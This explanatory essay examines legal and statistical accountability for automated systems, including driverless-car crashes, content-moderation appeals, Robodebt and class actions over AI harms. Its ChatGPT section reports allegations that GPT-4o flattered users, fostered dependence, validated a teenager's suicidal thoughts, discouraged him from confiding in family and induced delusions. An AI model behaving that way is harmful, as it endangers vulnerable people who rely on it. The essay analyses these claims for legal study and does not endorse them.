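*Better Than Whom?* takes seriously the objection that it's easy to say after any crash that the car should have been going slower. A standard invented after each crash would make every crash the software's fault. But in this case, the warning signs, such as the crossing guard, were there beforehand. The essay proposes setting firm rules in advance for places where the danger is obvious, such as schools at opening time and active construction sites. Elsewhere, companies would disclose what the car had detected and how it had responded, without being presumed at fault.

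NHTSA first said that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later watched video from the school and the car, and found that she had got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign. She then crossed quickly between that vehicle and the SUV in front, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. A driver might reasonably expect children to climb out of cars queuing beside a school. The preliminary report does not yet give a probable cause.

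Waymo's fleet record is of little use here, whichever way the investigators decide. It would be more useful to know how fast its cars usually drive past schools at drop-off time and how often they have to brake hard for a child. If 17 miles per hour was normal in those conditions, the question of whether that was too fast applies to every Waymo that passes a school.

### Tesla and the inattentive driver

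The case against Tesla involved a car with a human driver. In 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, when he looked down for a phone he had dropped. His car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. Tesla said that it would appeal and that the verdict would set back car safety and efforts to develop life-saving technology.

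That is the delay argument again, but it did not address the claims against the company. A pretrial ruling in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* discusses expert opinions that Tesla monitored drivers inadequately, let the system operate in unsuitable conditions, and failed to warn and train customers. Someone could believe Autopilot prevents many crashes and still think Tesla should have done more to keep drivers watching the road.

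Overall figures for driver assistance are also easy to misread. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis of one such feature in which early users had an estimated 11 percent more crashes with it on than off, after adjustments. Comparing these cars with the national average could hide the increase, because their other safety equipment offsets the added risk.

Geistfeld's threshold would not have protected Tesla, because it applies only to cars that drive themselves. He thought ordinary negligence law could deal with driver assistance, since a person is still behind the wheel. Pankey applies this reasoning to Joshua Brown, who was using Autopilot when his Tesla hit a truck in 2016, killing him. Brown had touched the wheel for 25 seconds of a 37-minute trip and received seven warnings. Pankey concludes that the evidence suggests he failed to take reasonable care.

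The jury in Miami also blamed the driver, but it assigned 33 percent of the responsibility to Tesla. Koopman and Widen warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person near a machine can end up taking the blame for its failures. If a company knows that people stop paying attention when a car mostly drives itself, a driver's inattention is partly a predictable result of the car's design. Dividing responsibility by percentages lets a jury account for both the driver's conduct and the design, though the evidence could not show that Tesla's share was exactly 33 percent rather than 25 or 40.

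### The German and British standards

Germany's 2017 ethics commission and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 use different benchmarks, but neither makes a fleet's record a general defence to a lawsuit. The German commission used positive risk balance to decide whether the state should license automated cars, and accepted that cars meeting this test could still pose some unavoidable risk. It favoured product liability for harm the cars then cause, so a maker could pass the licensing test and still have to pay for a defective product.

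The commission also limited what a car may do to improve the average. It rejected any general calculation that trades one person's life against another's, and said a car must not sacrifice people who play no part in creating the risk. So a car could not swerve into a pedestrian on the pavement to save its two passengers. Koopman and Widen note that the commission left some room for reducing the number of innocent people harmed when a crash is unavoidable.

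Britain's Act requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should meet the "careful and competent" benchmark, and they should make British roads safer overall. The second aim resembles the German test. In a 2022 report that preceded the Act, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, also recommended against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups.

"Careful and competent" can be read as a crash rate or as a description of good driving. The first reading would require a fleet to crash no more often than careful drivers do, but nobody knows how often they crash. Under the second, an investigator can ask whether a careful and competent driver would have passed the Santa Monica school at 17 miles per hour. This is more practical for a single crash and is close to how courts already judge human drivers.

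The principles guide decisions about authorising and supervising vehicles, so a company that failed to meet them would not automatically be liable to an injured person. The European Commission's 2020 report similarly treats regulating vehicles and assigning liability as separate tasks. It opposes extra risk for any group of road users, and it also recommends a fair way to assign responsibility and an effective way to compensate people injured by automated vehicles.

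## Can checks on a system's error rate replace appeals against its decisions?

Unlike a car crash, a wrong decision by software may leave only a letter or a notice on a screen. The person who receives it can often appeal the decision. Some scholars think regulators rely too heavily on such appeals, especially in *content moderation*, which means deciding which posts and accounts to remove from a social media platform.

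The best-known version of this argument is law professor Evelyn Douek's *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). Douek wrote that lawmakers think of platforms as something like courts, so they keep giving users more rights to appeal decisions. But a successful appeal corrects the decision on one post without changing the rule or software that removed it. Suppose a filter mistakes news reports about terrorism for recruitment videos and wrongly removes 50,000 posts. If users successfully appeal 1,000 of those removals, the other 49,000 posts stay down and the filter keeps making the same mistake. Douek called this kind of process "accountability theatre". She wanted regulators to use tools such as annual plans, quality checks and audits to examine the choices platforms make before any individual case arises.

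Another law professor, Kate Klonick, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that scholars had been describing moderation as a system for years. She also objected that nobody can understand the system without understanding the individual decisions that are part of it. In earlier research, she had found that human decisions about flagged posts fed back into the automatic filters. Klonick conceded that single decisions are imperfect signals of what needs to change and often come too late to help the user. But she doubted that more reports and audits would be any less theatrical, and she thought it dangerous to let a government agency police the "quality" of speech decisions when nobody had defined quality.

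Klonick gives good reasons to keep appeals, but she does not show that they reliably expose a system's faults. Whether they do depends on who appeals and on whether anyone who can change the system pays attention to the results.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires both appeals against individual decisions and checks on the system as a whole. Under Article 20, users can complain to the platform about a moderation decision, and the platform must reverse it if it was unjustified. Under Article 21, they can take the dispute to an independent body. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) explain that Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to manage systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and threats to fundamental rights.

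Under Article 20, platforms may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means". Griffin and Stallman (2024) argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* that this only requires people to supervise the complaints system, although it sounds like a right to have a person look at every complaint. They would rather have well-paid experts study representative samples of decisions than have overworked moderators glance at each one. However, they think people who lose their whole account should generally be able to talk to a person.

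Users challenged 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which compiles the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, counts 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome, 39.1 percent of which led to a reversal. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose how many succeeded.

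Reading those 45.3 million complaints at one minute each would take about 755,000 hours, or the work of roughly 830 people full time for six months. The largest platforms could easily afford that between them. At ten minutes each, it would take about 8,300 people. So the number of complaints does not rule out having a person look at each one quickly, but it makes anything resembling a hearing very expensive.

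Few people take their complaints to an outside body. Users submitted 14,989 disputes to these bodies in the same six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The bodies ruled against the platforms in 85.5 percent of the disputes they decided, but that figure is hard to interpret because some bodies rule for the user when a platform fails to send the disputed content.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how much this can matter. The centre, one of eleven certified bodies, made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026:

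| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content, agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Reviewed the content, disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Received no content, ruled for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre disagreed with platforms in 59 percent of the cases it could review. Including defaults, platforms lost 88 percent of cases. Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. Those users won, but nobody outside the platform had examined what they were accused of doing, and the platform did not have to follow the ruling.

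More recent figures are worse for the platforms. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that in the year to September 2026 the centre reviewed content in nearly 5,000 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 74 percent of them. Moderation may have got worse, but the mix of disputes also changed. Fraud and scams ranked fifth among the subjects of dispute in the earlier report and first between April and September 2026, and the centre tends to side with users who report scams.

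Outside appeals might also make platforms decide more carefully. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec found in a laboratory game that an outside dispute process made platforms' decisions more accurate, as Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) describe in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*. In the game, rulings were binding, users paid a fee to complain, and the platform covered the costs only if it lost. Under the DSA as it now works, rulings are not binding, users pay nothing, and platforms pay whether they win or lose, so being right saves a platform money only if it leads to fewer disputes. Sullivan and colleagues write from the viewpoint of an industry partnership, but they are right that the experiment tested a different system from the one Europe has.

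The appeals have at least revealed some patterns. The Appeals Centre disagreed with platforms in 70 percent of the cases it reviewed where they had left up reported hate speech, and in 65 percent of those where they had removed posts under rules on restricted goods. It has shared what it learned with the officials who write the EU's report on systemic risks. Klonick had this sort of link between single cases and the system in mind. The Commission opened a public call for evidence on the whole law, including complaints and outside disputes, on December 4, 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

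### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calls the reversal rate, 39.1 percent, the closest thing the law provides to a "self-graded error rate". The rate covers only decisions that somebody challenged, and people are more likely to challenge a decision they think is wrong, so it doesn't show that platforms get about four in ten of all decisions wrong.

Imagine two platforms that each remove a million posts. For simplicity, their reviewers judge every appeal correctly.

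| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong removals appealed, all reversed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct removals appealed, none reversed | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Reversal rate | 40% | 40% |
| True error rate | 1% | 10% |

Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes as Platform A, but its users appeal only 2 percent of them, compared with 20 percent on Platform A, perhaps because Platform B hides the appeal button. The two platforms therefore publish identical appeal figures, which omit the 98,000 people whom Platform B wrongly silenced and who never appealed.

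Equally good decisions can also have very different reversal rates, depending on who appeals. In late 2025, the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5 percent of the complaints it decided, while YouTube reversed 9.6 percent. SHEIN's original decisions may have been worse, or its sellers may have complained only when they had proof. YouTube also issued about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, and large numbers of weak complaints lower the reversal rate however accurate the original decisions were. The disability reversal rates in *Mathews v. Eldridge* similarly ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 percent, depending on who was counted.

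People who appeal are not a representative sample of the people a system has wronged. *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation* (Keller, 2022) points out that spammers and trolls file huge numbers of groundless appeals, and that genuine appeals tend to come from more privileged people, such as men. Interviews in *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) found that transgender users and sex workers faced significant barriers. Keller suggests that platforms might reach fairer outcomes by spending money on reviewing random samples of removals instead of on appeals.

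Reversals still give a minimum for the error rate, as in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta. If a platform reverses 47,000 of a million removals because those removals broke its own rules, at least 4.7 percent of the removals were wrong, regardless of who appealed. If it had promised to keep the error rate to 3 percent or less, it has broken that promise.

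Some reversals may be goodwill gestures or responses to new evidence from the user. But the promise allowed 30,000 mistakes, so the reversals still show that it was broken unless at least 17,000 of the 47,000, about 36 percent, were not admissions of error. An outsider can reach this conclusion early, as soon as the count of genuine reversals passes 30,000.

The same reasoning applies to harmful posts that a platform misses. If it removes a million posts and later removes another 140,000 because users reported them, its original checks caught at most 87.7 percent (1,000,000/1,140,000) of the posts it should have removed.

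A small number of reversals, however, does not show that a system makes few mistakes. A platform could get its count down to zero by rejecting every appeal. Reviewers who misread a rule in the same way as the software will also uphold its mistakes. There may also be no promise to test, because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, the DSA makes platforms publish indicators of accuracy but does not make them commit to a target beforehand. It also does not say how to calculate accuracy, so a platform could define it as the share of decisions that nobody overturned, and then look more accurate by rejecting more appeals.

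### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used averages to accuse hundreds of thousands of people of owing it money. The scheme, known as Robodebt, automated a simple division and involved no machine learning.

Australians on unemployment benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and higher earnings reduced that fortnight's payment. The tax office generally had only the total each employer had paid them over a longer period, often a full year. Centrelink, the benefits agency, had long compared the two sets of records to find people who might have under-reported. Its staff would then investigate, often by asking employers for pay records.

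Under Robodebt, a computer did the comparison and sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If people did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be several years old, the computer spread their income evenly over the period. It then recalculated their benefits for each fortnight and demanded the difference, often with a 10 percent penalty.

For example, a woman might have earned $26,000 from July to December, lost her job, and lawfully drawn benefits from January to June. The computer would have divided her $26,000 by 26, the number of fortnights in the Australian tax year, which runs from July to June.

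| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Each fortnight, July to December | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Each fortnight, January to June | $0 | $1,000 |
| Whole year | $26,000 | $26,000 |

Although the total for the year is right, the figure for every fortnight is wrong by $1,000. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, so an income of $1,000 would reduce it by $450. She drew benefits for 13 fortnights and owed nothing, but the computer would calculate a debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850, and the penalty would add $585.

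A man who earned $1,000 every fortnight, claimed benefits for the same half-year and hid his wages would have the same annual total as her, but he really would owe $5,850. The tax record would have been the same whether or not she had been overpaid, so it could justify asking her a question but could not establish a debt.

The government had reversed the burden of proof by making people disprove the average. Automation also let it pursue far more cases. Centrelink had been investigating about 20,000 of these discrepancies a year, and at its peak Robodebt was raising about that many a week.

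People did appeal, and some won. In 2017, Terry Carney, a long-serving member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal his rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at his level. Centrelink corrected the debts in those cases but kept using the same method for everyone else, a clear example of what worried Douek.

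But individual cases also helped end the scheme. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, Centrelink recalculated it as zero, which left her with little to sue over. Another woman, Deanna Amato, continued her own case. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone, and days later it conceded in court that Amato's debt was not valid. The government could disregard an unpublished tribunal ruling much more easily than a court's public declaration, even though both concerned one person's debt.

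When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about $751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. It also paid $112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million.

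A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet left out their warning. Holmes also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog that examined the scheme in 2017. She recommended that whenever the government automates decisions, it should give people a clear way to seek review and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms.

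Centrelink could have found out within weeks how often the average was wrong by picking 200 averaged debts at random and obtaining the pay records from employers. But officials already had a legal warning and a series of tribunal defeats. The bigger problem was that they lacked a reason to act on bad news, so they could have ignored a sample too.

### When quality checks change nothing

For about 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over benefits for American veterans, had staff lawyers check a random 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions for legal errors. If the lawyers found one, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out.

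In 2019, David Ames, Cassandra Handan-Nader, Daniel Ho and David Marcus compared the later outcomes of decisions the lawyers had read with those of decisions they had not. Decisions were selected for review at random, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often the higher court sent cases back.

The Board reported that more than nine in ten of its decisions were accurate, while the higher court sent back most of the ones it heard. Part of that gap comes from the bias in reversal rates, since veterans with good grounds are more likely to appeal. But that bias applies equally to decisions the staff lawyers had read and decisions they had not. If the lawyers had been catching the errors that mattered to the court, it would have sent back fewer of the decisions they had read. Ames and his colleagues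 concluded from internal records that the programme's two aims conflicted, because the Board wanted to report a high accuracy score and every error its reviewers recorded would lower it.

Replacing appeals with bulk checks creates a serious problem when an agency checks its own work, because the agency has a reason to miss mistakes that a veteran appealing her own case would have every reason to find.

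Sampling still finds errors that nobody appeals. Since 2001, the US Department of Labor has run a programme that checks whether denials of unemployment benefits were correct. If a state wrongly denies someone's claim and she doesn't appeal, such a check may be the only way to discover the error.

### The dispute over nH Predict

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth involves several of these problems. UnitedHealth runs private Medicare plans for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, based on the records of similar patients. The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family said that UnitedHealth stopped paying while he still needed care, and that they then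 spent more than $10,000 a month on his care until he died.

The families alleged that UnitedHealth pressed its staff to follow nH Predict's estimates even when a patient's own doctors disagreed. UnitedHealth replied that the program only helps plan care and does not decide coverage.

According to the complaint, patients who appealed won more than 90 percent of the time, and the lawyers called this the program's error rate. They also alleged that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. At least 180 refusals, or 0.18 percent, would then have been wrong, but we would know almost nothing about the 99,800 that nobody challenged. We can't tell from these figures whether the true error rate is tiny or enormous, which is a very good reason to check a random sample of the unchallenged refusals.

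In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the federal court in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them. He let the families pursue claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and its duty to act in good faith. He also excused them from finishing Medicare's appeals process before suing. He did not decide whether the program was accurate, and the contract claim may not depend on that. UnitedHealth said in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. If software made them instead, the insurer may have broken its promise even to patients for whom the program's estimates were right.

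### What each check can find

A random sample of decisions measures how often a system fails better than appeals do, because it includes people who never complain. But it is much worse at finding a rare fault. Suppose a benefits system makes a million decisions and mishandles the claims of 500 people who changed their surname halfway through the year. A random sample of 1,000 decisions has about a 61 percent chance of including none of them. If it includes one, the reviewer may take it for a one-off mistake. If only 2 percent of the 500 appeal, there will be ten complaints about the same fault, although someone still has to read them together and notice the pattern.

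An appeal can also bring in facts that the agency never had. A reviewer who reread the Robodebt files would have found a tax record for $26,000, a correct division by 26 and a correctly calculated debt. The evidence that the woman had earned nothing while on benefits was in her payslips and her employer's records, which somebody had to request.

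## How can people harmed by the same AI system seek redress?

People who want money for harm done by an AI system, rather than a new decision, usually have to sue, and suing over software is expensive. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation*, by Georgetown Law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (Washington University Law Review, February 2026), discusses this problem. A $100,000 claim is not worth bringing alone if experts charge $200,000 to work out what an algorithm did, but twenty people who shared that cost would pay $10,000 each.

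Whether people harmed by the same AI system can sue together depends largely on how alike their cases are. AI makes cases more alike when one program replaces many people's judgment. The women who sued Wal-Mart could not form a class, partly because thousands of managers had made separate decisions about pay. If one program had set everybody's pay, an expert could have tested it for bias once for all of them. Similarly, many American landlords who used to set rents separately now use software from RealPage, and plaintiffs in lawsuits over rents say that this amounts to price-fixing. The defendants reply that the software only recommends a rent, which each landlord can accept or reject. If they are right, the court would have to examine many separate decisions, as in the Wal-Mart case.

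AI makes cases less alike when it replaces something uniform. A brokerage that used to show every customer the same web page might now offer a chatbot. The chatbot's advice depends on what each customer types and partly on chance, because developers add some randomness to the output. Two customers with the same savings and goals could get different recommendations, and a court might have to read both conversations. Wilf-Townsend warns against exaggerating this effect, since human brokers also tell different customers different things.

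### Running the data again

His most hopeful example is a cancer-screening program, Algorithm A, that turns out to have been negligently designed. Another program, Algorithm Z, meets the legal standard of care. The patients' data still exist, so an expert can run the data through Z. A patient has a valid claim if A misdiagnosed her, Z would have diagnosed her correctly, and the mistake injured her.

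In an ordinary malpractice case, doctors would argue over each patient's scan. Here the court has to decide only once whether Z is a fair comparison, and a computer can then check every patient. Each patient could have used the same test if she had sued alone, so the test should satisfy the rule in *Tyson Foods*.

Suppose program A missed 300 cancers, and Z, a careful program run on the same scans, finds 200 of them. A court that knew only those totals might pay each of the 300 patients two thirds of her loss. The rerun identifies the 200 patients a careful program would have helped, so the court can compensate them in full. Each patient's result is evidence about her own case because it depends on her own scan.

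The weak point is the choice of Z. Wilf-Townsend notes, when discussing biased software, that two programs can be equally good overall and still disagree about particular people. Suppose a third program, Y, also finds 200 of the 300 cancers, but only 150 of them are the same ones that Z finds. Then 150 patients qualify whichever program the court uses, 50 qualify under neither, and the other 100 win or lose depending on the court's choice. The lawyers will fight over that choice. If the patients' side persuades the court to use a program that is better than the law requires, the company will pay for mistakes that a careful competitor would also have made.

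The rerun doesn't measure losses either. A six-month delay may do one patient very little harm but take away another's chance of a cure, so someone still has to examine what happened to each patient. A woman with a very rare tumour may get nothing. If neither program was trained on tumours like hers, Z will miss hers too, even if an attentive doctor would have spotted it.

### How many people are in crisis?

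Chatbots are a much harder case. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis in a given week. The percentages are tiny, but they represent many people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

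| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Good responses in hard tests, earlier GPT-5 | Good responses in hard tests, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so we can't add the numbers. The numbers are also far from exact because, as OpenAI explained, small differences in measurement greatly change the result when something is this rare. Wrongly flagging one in every 2,000 ordinary users would add about 400,000 people. The company called the figures its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially.

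For the last two columns, an automated grader compared the model's responses with OpenAI's own guidelines in more than 1,000 conversations per row. OpenAI chose conversations likely to make the model fail, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. So multiplying the 9 percent failure rate on suicide by 1.2 million people would be a mistake.

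OpenAI estimated that, in ordinary use, responses falling short of its guidelines had become 65 percent less common since August in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and about 80 percent less common in those about emotional attachment. It didn't give the rates, so a 65 percent fall could be from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. If each of the 1.2 million people in the suicide row had one relevant exchange a week, the first fall would leave 42,000 poor responses a week and the second would leave 4,200.

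We can't tell from this how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of those users were presumably in crisis before they opened it, and some may have got help because of a good response.

### The lawsuits

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, in what their lawyers at Edelson PC (2026) call the first wrongful death lawsuit against the company. They allege that the model he used, GPT-4o, made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the lawsuit's claim that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

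Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four over deaths and three from people who said ChatGPT had given them delusions. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for one judge to manage all eight cases, arguing that they involved the same version of the same product and the same defendants. Judge Stephen Murphy agreed in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), by which time there were twelve cases. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it. The order paused their lawsuit and the others until a new judge took over.

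Coordination is much looser than a class action. The plaintiffs share the work of gathering evidence and arguing over the law, but each keeps a separate lawsuit, and the cases need not go to trial together. California courts have allowed it even when the injuries differ widely. A trial judge refused to coordinate 600 breast-implant cases because the implants, warnings and injuries were all different, but an appeals court overruled him because the lawyers could still prepare the cases more efficiently together.

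The new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August 2026, almost a year after the Raines sued. By then Microsoft was also a defendant, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four more people sued on October 14, and their lawyers expected those cases to join the others. One of the new lawsuits concerns a 15-year-old's death, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs.

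That same day, eight state attorneys general filed their own lawsuits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. Florida had already sued in June. The day before the eight states sued, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

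The lawsuits over deaths and delusions are individual, while the proposed class action is about data, as we would expect from Wilf-Townsend's argument. If OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, it did much the same thing to every child, whereas each person's conversations with ChatGPT were different.

### What the rates can prove

OpenAI's estimates are good evidence that the danger was foreseeable. A company that knows over a million people a week may be discussing suicide with its product can't call such a conversation a freak event. But the first eight plaintiffs sued over harm that arose in or after April 2025, and OpenAI didn't publish its estimates until the end of October. To show what the company knew in April, the plaintiffs will need its internal records. Someone harmed by ChatGPT in 2026 could rely on the published figures.

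The improvement is also evidence that a safer design was possible. OpenAI reported large gains within about two months. It also asked clinicians to compare the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the model in the first eight lawsuits. They found that GPT-5 gave 52 percent fewer undesirable answers in hard conversations about self-harm and suicide. But courts often restrict the use of later repairs as proof of earlier fault, and injuries may not have fallen by the same amount.

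Running the old conversations through GPT-5 as Algorithm Z could give strong evidence about a single reply, but not about how the rest of a conversation would have gone. Suppose experts take one message from a man in crisis, together with everything that came before it, and submit it 1,000 times to each model. The old model gives a dangerous reply 300 times and the new one 30 times. The relative risk is 10, so the chance that the old design was responsible for the dangerous reply he received is (10 − 1)/10, or 90 percent. A cancer scan stays the same whichever program reads it, but if ChatGPT had answered differently, the man would have written something different next, and no test can show what.

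The transcripts are still better evidence than most injured people have. They record exactly what the software produced and how the person responded, sometimes over months. A jury can read them alongside medical records and the testimony of friends and relatives. Comparing ChatGPT users with other people would be much less helpful, because people already in distress may use chatbots more.

Rates for single replies can also make long conversations look safer than they are. If 1 percent of replies are bad and the failures are independent, someone who gets 200 replies has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one bad reply. Real failures are probably not independent, since a conversation that has gone wrong is likely to keep going wrong. OpenAI tested long conversations separately and estimated that its latest models were over 95 percent reliable in them.

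A driverless car does the same job as a human driver, so we can compare their crash rates. It's much less clear whom to compare a chatbot with. Some of its users would otherwise have talked to a therapist, some to a friend, and some to nobody. A chatbot that responds badly to 3 percent of people in crisis may be worse than a trained counsellor and better than most friends, though nobody has counted how often friends respond badly. Experts don't fully agree on what a good response is, either. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had chosen randomly between two ratings.

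### Suing over what everyone shares

If the conversations are too different to try together, the plaintiffs can sue over decisions OpenAI made before the conversations began. The lawyers in the California cases object to features that every plaintiff used, including humanlike mannerisms, a tendency to flatter and a memory that stored intimate details. The question of whether OpenAI tested those features properly and warned people about them has the same answer for every plaintiff. Wilf-Townsend calls this moving liability "upstream" and expects it to make claims easier to combine.

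A shared lawsuit over the product's design would work fairly well for the woman who lost $1 million in a group whose other members each lost about $100,000. The California lawyers estimated that their first eight cases would need evidence from at least 20 company employees and 15 experts, which few families could pay for alone. She would still have her own trial on what the product did to her and what she lost. But she would give up time and control, as the Raines found, and the shared case would concentrate on the features that hurt the most people. If she was harmed by one wrong answer about her medicine and not by the product's flattery, a finding about flattery wouldn't help her.

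Moving liability to AI developers does not make people's losses equal, either. Authors are suing developers for training models on their books, and it can be fairly easy to check whether a particular book was in the training data. Even so, Cindy Chang argues in a New York University law journal that courts cannot certify the vast majority of proposed classes that seek actual damages.

A legislature could avoid the problem by making a company liable for using a forbidden system, whatever the result. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant sued a pharmacy chain over video interviews assessed by AI software, allegedly for honesty among other things. Massachusetts bans employers from requiring lie-detector tests, and the applicant argues that the interview was such a test. If that is right, everyone who took the interview has a claim, including the people who got jobs, and the court does not need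 to determine how the software scored them.

Such a rule is simple and gives companies a strong reason to obey, but the payments have little to do with how much each person was harmed. At $1,000 per person, a company with a million users would owe $1 billion even if it had seriously hurt only ten of them. The woman who lost $1 million would get $1,000. She would be no worse off if she could still sue for the rest, but if the class judgment settled all her claims, she would have to leave the class in time or lose the right to recover the rest. Wilf-Townsend adds that such claims may be hard to bring in federal court, where a plaintiff generally has to show a concrete injury.

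### Estimating each person's award

Other scholars have looked for ways to revive the statistical methods that the Supreme Court rejected in *Wal-Mart*. According to Abramowicz's summary, the law professor Jay Tidmarsh proposed in *Resurrecting Trial by Statistics* (2015) that courts use these methods only to set *presumptive* awards, which stand unless somebody shows that they are wrong.

Suppose the presumptive award is $100,000, either side can challenge it, and a challenge costs each side $40,000. A claimant will challenge it only if she lost more than $140,000, and the company only if she lost less than $60,000. For losses in between, both sides accept the $100,000 average. The woman who lost $1 million ends up with $960,000 after costs instead of $100,000, but she has to know that her case is unusual and be well enough to fight it. That is a lot to ask of someone recovering from psychosis,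 and Robodebt showed the harm that can result when people have to disprove an average.

Fewer people would need to challenge the first estimate if it were more accurate. Salib (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions*, proposed using machine learning to produce a better one. The court would pick a representative sample of the class and have a jury decide those cases in full. Engineers would then train a model on the evidence and verdicts to predict what the jury would decide. The model would use each remaining class member's evidence to predict a separate verdict for that person. In the diagnostic example, Algorithm Z could identify the patients with valid claims, and a model like Salib's could estimate what each of them had lost.

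The woman with the $1 million loss should do better than under a simple average, as long as the sample used to build the model includes cases like hers. If she is the only such case among 1,000 and the jury hears 100, the sample has a 90 percent chance of leaving her out. Even if ten people share her condition, the chance that it includes none of them is still about 35 percent. Her estimate would then have to be based on people who were hurt in other ways, and it would probably be too low.

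Salib also describes a weaker version, in which either side can challenge the model's answer. This version is better for her because it gives most people an estimate based on their own evidence and lets her correct a bad one. Salib responds to the charge that the model is a black box by pointing out that juries don't explain their decisions either. This is less reassuring, because a jury's hidden mistake normally affects one case, while the model would repeat its mistake in hundreds.

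*Personalized Class Actions*, a reply to Salib, questions whether the sample trials are necessary. In a case about pay, a court could use the company's records to calculate what it paid men with the same experience, store and job as each woman, and award her the difference. The reply concedes that this is much harder for injuries, because no records show what a person would otherwise have had. It's difficult to see what the formula would contain for a delusion that grew over months of conversation. The reply also agrees with the Texas asbestos lawyers that a defendant paying the right total has little to complain about, but the woman with the $1 million loss could still complain on her own behalf.

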